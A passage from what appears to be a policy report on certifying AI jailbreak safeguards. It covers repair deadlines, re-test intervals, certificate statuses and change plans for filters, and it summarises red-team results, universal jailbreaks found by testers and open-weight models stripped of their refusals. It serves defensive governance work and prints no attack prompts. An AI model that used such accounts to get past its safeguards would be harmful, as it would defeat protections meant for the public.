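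The attackers had some advantages that they might not have against a commercial chatbot. The researchers didn't tightly limit computing power, and they gave the automated search each filter's confidence scores. Most of the filters were also smaller models than those leading developers use. The results still show that a near-zero success rate on a fixed list of attacks is very weak evidence of security, though they don't show that every safeguard will fail nine times out of ten.

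The findings of Peng's and Nasr's teams are compatible. A quick repair can stop people who keep using the old jailbreak, which may be most of them, but do little against someone who adapts. A re-test should therefore include some open-ended attempts by skilled testers who know what the developer changed. For the tutor, two testers might spend 20 hours each on the new filter, which is far less than the original 200 hours but enough to find an obvious way round it.

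Evidence from 2026 is mixed. When people attacked filters of Anthropic's original design again, they found 13 serious jailbreaks in 695,000 queries, and four of these jailbreaks worked on all eight target questions. Earlier testers had spent over 3,000 hours attacking a filter of this kind without finding a universal jailbreak. Testers found two serious jailbreaks in Anthropic's next design in 226,000 queries, about half the earlier rate. This is weak evidence of an improvement, because at the old rate they would have expected about four and would have found two or fewer by luck roughly one time in five.

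Participants in the bounty programme tested a third design, which needed less computation, and found no jailbreak that worked fully on every question. Experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools, so a clean result should be treated with caution. The final design withstood more than 1,700 hours of testing. *Constitutional Classifiers++* gives some reason to think that repeated repairs can make a filter both stronger and less annoying to users, although Anthropic tested its own product.

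The leaderboard's results for GPT-5.5 need similar caution. Its tests found no universal jailbreak, whereas experts at the AI Security Institute developed one in six hours. OpenAI may have repaired the model between the two tests. But the leaderboard used only attacks that do not adapt to the model's answers, so its results cannot rule out a jailbreak like the institute's.

### Sorting changes into minor and major

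Under the EUCC, a repair for an exploitable flaw is normally a major change that needs re-evaluation. If the same rule applied to AI, every serious jailbreak would lead to weeks of testing. A certification body could instead sort changes by how much they could weaken the certified claim:

| Change | Suggested class | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a filter that can only block more | Minor | It cannot let through anything that the product blocked before |
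| Retraining a filter on new jailbreaks under the same written rules | Minor if it passes all four tests | It may miss something that the old filter caught |
| Loosening a filter or narrowing its rules | Major | It deliberately lets more requests through |
| Retraining or replacing the model | Major | Any answer could change |
| Offering a new kind of access | Major | Attackers may be able to do things that testers never tried |

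The last row includes letting customers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data). Anthropic similarly reviews its safeguards before it releases a significantly different model, puts a model into a new product or offers access that makes safeguards harder to enforce.

If retraining a filter counts as a minor change, small losses can add up over many updates. Suppose an update passes as long as it blocks at most half a percentage point fewer attacks than the previous version. After ten updates, a filter that originally blocked 99% of attacks might block only 94%, even though every update passed. The certification body should therefore compare each new filter with the one it originally certified.

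### A change plan for a filter

The developer and the certification body can agree on most of this before anyone finds a jailbreak, as medical-device manufacturers do with predetermined change control plans. A plan for the tutor's answer filter could contain:

- **Permitted changes.** The maker may retrain the filter on newly reported techniques or make it more sensitive. It may not change the underlying model, loosen the rules or open the tutor to new groups of users.
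- **A fixed scope.** The plan sets out which answers the filter must block and which it must allow. Anthropic has published a list of this kind for Fable 5, with four categories from prohibited to benign, but reserves the right to change it. In a certified plan, changing the list would be a major change.
- **Pass marks.** The reported attack must fail 300 times out of 300. Variants may succeed no more than 1% of the time, and the filter must do at least as well on earlier attacks as the certified version. It may wrongly refuse no more than 0.5% of 10,000 ordinary questions from pupils.
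- **Independent checks.** The certification body keeps its variants secret, tests the live website and gives its testers 20 hours each to get round the repair.
- **A response to failure.** The maker may install the new filter immediately, but the temporary restriction stays until the filter has passed.

The figures are illustrative, and a filter against chemical weapons would need stricter ones. Without the limit on refusals, the maker could pass every security test by making the system refuse nearly everything.

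Anthropic's June repair would probably have counted as a permitted change under a similar plan. It is less clear whether the repair would have passed, because Anthropic gave no figure for the extra refusals.

### When a repair cannot reach everyone

A repair protects only the people whose copy of the product receives it. Some customers stay on an older version because they have tested it with their own software. If the tutor's maker repairs version 2.1 and leaves version 2.0 running for a few schools, pupils at those schools can still use the trick.

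The EUCC's rule for flaws that nobody can fix would support withdrawing the certificate for version 2.0. This would warn schools not to rely on that version and give the maker a reason to repair it. But a sudden withdrawal could push schools onto a newer version they haven't tried, which may not be safer. For example, a customer who moved from Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.5 would have escaped the known biology jailbreaks but faced at least as many in other areas. If the maker runs both versions itself, it can often put the new filter in front of the old model. The certification body should give the maker a short time to do so, and withdraw the old version's certificate if it refuses.

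Customers may also be able to switch a safeguard off. Anthropic exempts some organisations from its filters after checking their identity, security and need for the exemption. These exemptions don't invalidate a certificate that covers only accounts with the filters on, but the certificate should state that exempt accounts exist, because somebody could steal one. If any customer can switch the filters off without a check, an attacker can do so too, without a jailbreak. A certificate that ignored this option would be misleading, and the certification body should withdraw it unless the developer restricts the option.

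The hardest case is a model whose weights anyone can download. The developer can publish a repaired version but cannot make people replace their copies. Anyone with a copy can also remove the filters and train the model to stop refusing. Models altered this way are now common enough that researchers use them as tools. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026), which compares ways of grading jailbreaks, used an "Uncensored" version of the downloadable model Qwen3.8 as a grader.

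The argument against withdrawing the certificate is that it would not take the model away from any attacker and could hurt careful users. A hospital might run the model on its own computers, behind its own filter, for staff who have no access to the weights. If its insurer required a certified model, the hospital might have to switch off a system that still resists misuse by its staff.

But if the certificate claims that the model itself resists misuse, that claim is false for anyone who can remove the safeguards, and no later repair will make it true. The certification body should withdraw the claim or, better, never certify it. It could instead certify the hospital's system, including the filter and the controls on staff access. The hospital could then repair and re-test its filter as any other operator would. Its certificate would not cover the copies that other people run, so the public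 would need some other protection against those.

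## Setting expiry dates, re-test intervals and the status of an AI certificate

An expiry date does little to keep an AI certificate accurate, because a jailbreak can disprove its safety claim within days while the certificate still has years to run. Accuracy depends far more on how quickly somebody notices the jailbreak and the developer repairs the safeguard. A certification body still needs an expiry date as a backstop, and regular re-tests to look for attacks that nobody has reported. It also needs a way to tell the public that a certificate is in doubt while it decides whether to withdraw it.

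### How long safeguards have held

Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's tests of its own filters and from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). *Constitutional Classifiers* describes Anthropic's first two tests, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes the later ones. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two unnamed models released six months apart. The figure for GPT-5.5 comes from The Decoder, and the figure for GPT-5.6 comes from a summary of OpenAI's safety documentation by the security company Penligent.

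| Testers and target | Date | Time spent | Universal jailbreaks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 183 bounty hunters, Anthropic's prototype filters | Two months, before February 2025 | Over 3,000 hours in total | None |
| 339 volunteers, Anthropic's filters | 3–10 February 2025 | About 3,700 hours in total | One |
| Bounty hunters, Anthropic's original design again | Published January 2026 | 27 hours on average for each jailbreak | Four |
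| Bounty hunters, Anthropic's second design | Published January 2026 | 100 hours for the jailbreak | One |
| Bounty hunters, Anthropic's final design | Published January 2026 | 1,736 hours in total | None |
| AISI, a leading model | 2024–25 | 10 minutes | One |
| AISI, a model released six months later | 2024–25 | Over 7 hours | One |
| AISI, GPT-5.5 | 2026 | 6 hours | One |
| AISI, GPT-5.6 | Until the launch in July 2026 | A few hours for some | At least one in every round |

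The totals in the table include everyone's failed attempts, whereas AISI's figures are the time its experts needed to succeed. For GPT-5.6, AISI's testers also had extensive access that ordinary users lack. A product can therefore withstand thousands of hours of attempts by people of varying skill, and a specialist can still jailbreak it in an afternoon. By December 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

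The private test of the prototype also produced a false alarm. One participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, but the paper *Constitutional Classifiers* attributes it to a programming error that let a short piece of text through after the filter had flagged it. Anthropic reasonably did not count this against the filter, but a certification body would have to count it against the product, because an attacker gets the same answer whether the filter misses it or a programming error lets it through.

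Anthropic's final design has the best record, but 1,736 hours is too short a test to prove much. A filter that takes an average of 3,700 hours of attempts to break, as the volunteers' result suggests, would survive 1,736 hours about 63% of the time. The count of lesser failures is slightly better evidence. Testers made about 198,000 attempts and found one serious jailbreak, which got answers to most but not all of the questions. At the original design's rate, they would have expected nearly four such jailbreaks, and would have found one or none only about 12% of the time.

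How long a safeguard holds also depends on the type of harm. AISI researcher Xander Davies reports in his talk *State of Jailbreaks* that the same model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harms. A certificate with one expiry date for both would be misleading about at least one, so the claim about each type of harm needs its own re-test interval and status.

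The newest figures are refusal rates, which are harder to turn into a validity period. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of requests that get through has fallen by about four-fifths, but that doesn't show how long a persistent attacker would need to succeed.

A model's refusal rate on single prompts can be a poor guide to how well it resists attacks over a longer conversation. In a test by the technology company Cisco, reported in Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026), single prompts rarely got past GPT-5.4, but attackers who could continue the conversation succeeded nearly 25% of the time. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did relatively badly on single prompts but had the lowest attack success rate of all 15 models in conversations, about 8%.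 Switching on Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning mode roughly halved its attack success rate from 88%, so a certificate also has to specify that setting.

### Why repair speed matters more than the expiry date

We can convert the hours of effort needed to break a system into calendar days if we know how many hours attackers spend on it each day. If a chatbot takes 3,700 hours of attempts to break and attackers spend about 40 hours a day on it, a jailbreak that disproves the certified claim will appear roughly every 90 days.

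If these jailbreaks arrive at random and nobody repairs anything, the chance that the claim is still true after *t* days is e^(−*t*/90). That is 72% after 30 days, 37% after 90 days and 2% after a year.

Now suppose that the developer learns of each jailbreak immediately and repairs the safeguard in *r* days. The claim is true for 90 days on average, then false for *r* days, then true again. Over a long period it is true for 90 ÷ (90 + *r*) of the time:

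| Repair time | Share of the time the claim is true | False days per year |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days, the FDA's limit for avoiding a formal report | 60% | 146 |
| 19 days, from the order against Fable 5 to its return | 83% | 64 |
| 3 days | 97% | 12 |

The certificate's term does not appear in the formula, so with 19-day repairs the claim is true 83% of the time whether the certificate lasts one year or five. A shorter term helps only if renewal leads somebody to find or fix a jailbreak that they otherwise would not have.

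The result doesn't depend much on the assumption that jailbreaks come one at a time. If new ones can arrive while the developer is still fixing the previous one, and each takes 19 days to fix, the share falls from 83% to 81%.

The result depends heavily on the 90-day average gap between universal jailbreaks, which is a guess. The volunteers found one in 3,700 hours, which is statistically compatible with an average of anything from about 700 hours to well over 100,000. A more popular chatbot would also attract more attackers. With ten times as many, the average gap would shrink to nine days, and the claim would be true only 32% of the time with 19-day repairs, or 75% with three-day repairs. A certification body should therefore require faster repairs from a product with millions of users than from a homework tutor used in one school.

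### Attacks that nobody reports

The developer cannot start a repair until it knows about the jailbreak, and many attackers have no reason to tell anyone. If a jailbreak stays secret for 60 days on average, the claim is false for those 60 days as well as during the repair. The claim is then true 53% of the time with 19-day repairs and 59% with three-day repairs, so faster repairs gain six percentage points instead of 14.

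Finding attacks sooner helps much more. If rewards for researchers and better monitoring cut the secret period from 60 days to ten, three-day repairs would keep the claim true 87% of the time. A certificate that sets a deadline for repairs but does nothing about detection may therefore leave most of the problem unsolved.

Scheduled re-tests can find jailbreaks that attackers keep to themselves. Suppose nobody reports any jailbreaks, but each re-test finds every working one and the developer fixes them at once. With a re-test every *T* days, the claim is true for (90 ÷ *T*) × (1 − e^(−*T*/90)) of the time. This is 85% with monthly re-tests, 63% with quarterly ones and 24% with yearly ones. These are upper limits, since no real re-test finds everything.

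The certification body has to re-test at intervals of no more than a third of the expected gap if it wants the claim to be true about 85% of the time without relying on reports. Monthly re-tests by two testers who spend 20 hours each would take 480 hours a year, more than twice the 200 hours of free attempts in the tutor's original evaluation. It would be cheaper to run known attacks automatically every week and bring in skilled testers every quarter. OpenAI already re-tests new models against jailbreaks from earlier rounds. The weekly run would catch an old hole that an update has reopened, but would probably miss a new kind of attack.

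### Attackers who learn from each repair

The model also assumes that jailbreaks are as likely to appear in one week as in the next, but the successes in Anthropic's seven-day public challenge came late. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, and four participants did so in the last two. If the four successes had fallen at random over the week, the chance of all of them coming in the last two days would have been (2/7)^4, or less than 1%.

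The quiet first week did not predict the second. This may be because participants had to clear the questions one after another, and because Anthropic announced cash prizes on the third day, which probably brought in more effort. But attackers of a real product also build on earlier progress, and they too may become more interested over time.

Skill changes the rate even more. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard*, 63 of 1,000 randomly assembled attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal jailbreaks (about 6%), compared with 385 of 500 attacks assembled with expert guidance (77%). Both sets drew on the same public techniques. Attackers who learn which combinations work on a product can expect a similar advantage the next time its developer repairs it.

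If the average gap between a repair and the next jailbreak falls from 90 days to 30 as attackers gain experience, the claim holds 61% of the time with 19-day repairs and 91% with three-day repairs. The gap can also grow. AISI's time to find a jailbreak for biological misuse rose from ten minutes to seven hours, which suggests that it grew there. Nobody can predict whether the gap will shrink or grow for a particular product, so the certification body should shorten the re-test interval after each confirmed jailbreak and lengthen it only after several clean re-tests.

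The expiry date then has the limited purpose of forcing a full evaluation, in which evaluators check whether the original claim still describes the right attacker and the right kind of harm. In re-tests, they take that claim as given. One year seems a sensible limit for a public chatbot, because its users, abilities and competitors may all have changed by then.

### Terms and re-tests in current schemes

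The EU's AI Act lets certificates last much longer. Notified bodies issue them, as they do medical-device certificates. According to the European Commission's *Article 44*, a certificate can last up to five years for AI systems covered by Annex I, which includes AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The limit is four years for systems covered by Annex III, which lists sensitive uses such as recruitment. The provider can ask for an extension, which depends on a re-assessment.

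In the simple model, an unrepaired claim has about a one in 11 million chance of surviving for four years, so a buyer would be badly wrong to read a four-year certificate under the Act as a promise about jailbreaks. The Act's certificates also cover matters such as risk management and record-keeping, which a jailbreak does not disprove.

When a certified system stops meeting the requirements, the AI Act applies a rule similar to the one in the EU's medical-device law. Under *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 – 60)* of the Medical Device Regulation, the notified body must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate unless the manufacturer corrects the problem by an "appropriate deadline". The notified body sets that deadline, gives reasons for its decision and enters any change of status in an electronic system. The AI Act also gives providers a right of appeal. Because the law doesn't fix the deadline,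 the notified body can adapt it to the flaw, but buyers cannot know in advance how long an inaccurate certificate may stay in force.

Nobody has much experience of this yet. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 44* gives 2 August 2026 as the article's start date, but *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that the EU has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. There may be few certificates to suspend before the new dates.

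California's SB 813 relies on audits. The California State Assembly's *SB 813*, a committee analysis written before the final amendments, defines two kinds. One checks whether an AI system complies with state law, and the other assesses it against an "advanced safety standard". The second kind could include a claim about jailbreaks. But an audit report covers a particular period, and a jailbreak discovered a month later does not change its findings. Unless the standard or the contract sets a date for the next assessment, a customer cannot tell when to stop relying on the last one.

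AIUC-1, a voluntary standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), comes closest to the recommended model. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from a company that sells customer-service AI, says that a certificate lasts 12 months and stays valid only with technical testing at least every three months. This improves on the Common Criteria, where the sponsor decides whether to re-test. But a jailbreak that spreads the day after a re-test could work for nearly three months before the next one, so the certification body also has to act on reports.

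### Four statuses, with a deadline for each

A certification body that can only leave a certificate alone or withdraw it will probably wait too long to act, because withdrawal is drastic and the first evidence is usually uncertain. Two intermediate statuses would let it act sooner. The deadlines below are suggestions for a chatbot that runs on its developer's own servers.

| Status | Trigger | Who decides | Deadline |
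|---|---|---|---|
| **In force** | The product passed its latest test, and no known jailbreak disproves the claim | The certification body | Re-test within three months; full evaluation within a year |
| **Under review** | Testers have reproduced a reported jailbreak, or cannot rule it out after two working days | The certification body's technical staff | A decision within five more working days |
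| **Suspended** | A jailbreak disproves the claim and still works, or the developer has missed a re-test | A panel that played no part in issuing the certificate | Repair and re-test within 42 days |
| **Withdrawn** | The developer misses that deadline, cannot repair the safeguard, or has hidden a jailbreak | The same panel, with a right of appeal | Final; a new certificate needs a full evaluation |

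The 42 days match the EUCC's normal limit on suspension. The EUCC's one-year maximum may suit a chip that needs new hardware, but fixing a filter rarely takes that long, and the AI certificate would expire before a year's suspension ended.

Because a certificate is suspended only if the jailbreak "still works", the developer can avoid suspension by blocking the jailbreak. Suppose that on a Tuesday morning a teacher reports a jailbreak that defeats the homework tutor. The certification body reproduces it that afternoon and puts the certificate under review. On Wednesday the developer blocks all questions about exercises in the answer book. The jailbreak no longer works, so the certificate can stay in force for the restricted tutor, with a note about the restriction. If the developer did nothing, the panel would have to suspend the certificate by the following Tuesday.

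For the most dangerous jailbreaks, the panel should be able to suspend the certificate within 24 hours and complete its week-long review afterwards. This would apply, for example, if the first evidence suggests that a jailbreak gives substantial help with a biological weapon. The Frontier Model Forum's severity ratings could define such cases once the framework is final. The certification body must also alert the regulator.

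Fixed triggers would make it harder to treat similar products differently. Forkast points out that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 broadly in July 2026 despite AISI's universal jailbreaks, weeks after the US government had restricted Fable 5 over a jailbreak that may have been less serious. There may be good reasons for the difference, including the unusual access AISI's testers had, but no published rule explained it. Under this ladder, the certification body would judge each jailbreak against the claim made for that model and publish the result.

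A public register should list each certificate's current status, the exact version and settings it covers, the date of the last re-test and every earlier change of status. It should also give the number of confirmed jailbreaks and how long each took to fix. This history would help a buyer choose between two certified chatbots if, for example, one had been suspended for 12 days in the past year and the other for 64.

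Contracts need to refer to these statuses. If an insurer cancelled cover as soon as a certificate came under review, customers would lose protection because of a report that might be wrong. The insurer could instead continue cover during a review, and also during a suspension if the customer applies the restrictions the certification body recommends.

### False alarms and hostile reports

Most reports that a certification body receives will probably be wrong or out of scope. Suppose it gets 200 reports a year about one product, of which four are genuine and one in ten of the rest look plausible. If staff announced a review for every plausible report, they would announce about 20 mistaken reviews and four justified ones, and buyers would soon learn to ignore the certificate's status. If staff first tried to reproduce each reported jailbreak, and only one in 200 of the bad reports passed that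 check, they would announce about one mistaken review a year.

Companies also announce jailbreaks to attract attention. On 11 February 2026 a South Korean AI safety company said it had bypassed Claude Opus 4.6 within 30 minutes of the model's release and obtained instructions for biochemical weapons (AIM Intelligence's *Leading AI Model Claude Opus 4.6 Bypassed in 30 Minutes* (2026)). The claim may well be true, but it comes from a press release by a company that gains from the publicity. Because such an allegation is serious, a certification body should ask for the full method and test it within two days, but it should not suspend a certificate on the basis of the press release alone. If the company refuses to share the method, the certificate should stay in force unless the certification body's own tests find a problem.

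A competitor might pay people to break a certified product. The minimum cost of breaking even the two strongest models on FAR.AI's leaderboard, about $14,200, would not deter a large company. But the motive doesn't matter if the jailbreak works. Muddy Waters stood to profit when it published its allegations about St. Jude's pacemakers, and the FDA later confirmed that the devices were vulnerable. Amazon, whose researchers found the Fable 5 jailbreak, invests in Anthropic but also develops its own models.

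The more serious danger is that a competitor saves up several jailbreaks and reports a new one each time the developer finishes a repair. Five jailbreaks reported in turn could keep a certificate suspended for 95 days, whereas the suspension might last 19 days if they were reported together. The certification body can discourage this by paying only the first person to report each jailbreak, since someone who waits may lose the reward. That won't deter a competitor who doesn't need the money. The developer's best protection is a quick restriction that covers the whole weakness, which could also make the saved jailbreaks useless.

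Limiting how often the certification body may suspend a certificate would be a mistake, even to protect developers. If a fifth reported jailbreak works, the certificate's claim is false, and customers need to know that regardless of why someone reported it.

### Certifiers paid by the companies they certify

A certification body that suspends certificates readily may lose customers to one that doesn't. This conflict of interest is worse if the body also helps its customers prepare for certification. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, says that AIUC's team first works with a company to close gaps and then runs the technical tests, before a separate certification audit. The audit firm Schellman says it acts only as an independent assessor, not a consultant. This separation is useful, but the auditor still relies partly on tests run by an organisation that helped the company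 prepare for them.

The panel in the table is meant to reduce this pressure, because its members don't sell certificates or advise developers. It would also help if the developer paid for the year's re-tests in advance, with no refund after a suspension. Neither measure stops a developer from choosing a more lenient certification body the following year.

The register could expose lenient certification bodies by showing, for each one, how many confirmed jailbreaks its own re-tests found and how many outsiders found. If a body's re-tests found none over two years while outsiders found 12 in the same products, buyers would have good reason to doubt its certificates. A body could improve its figures by discouraging outside reports, so researchers also need to be able to report to the register's operator.

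A public authority must also be able to act against the certification body. Under Article 36 of the AI Act (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya), a certification body, which the Act calls a notified body, must tell the providers concerned within ten days if it loses its designation, even temporarily. The authority that designated the body must assess how the loss affects the certificates the body issued. Those providers' customers could learn of the loss from a register on the first day.

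### Announcing a suspension while the jailbreak still works

Attackers can infer from a public suspension that somebody has found a working jailbreak. They probably learn little from this, since AISI's record suggests that skilled testers can find one in almost any model. A notice that names the type of harm, the feature involved and the version affected is more useful to them, because it can save them much of the search.

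The certification body could therefore delay the notice for up to three days while the developer restricts the product. A longer delay would mainly protect the developer's reputation, while customers kept relying on a claim that the certification body knew to be false. If the jailbreak is already circulating, there is no reason to delay. Every pupil in the class had the tutor jailbreak by the first evening, so a secret suspension would have hidden the jailbreak only from the teachers.

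The notice should give customers the information they need to protect themselves, but omit the attack method. For the tutor, it could read: "Suspended on 12 March. Pupils can obtain full solutions from version 2.0. Do not use it for graded homework. Re-test due by 23 April." A teacher can act on this the same day, and a pupil at another school would learn very little from it about how to word the request.
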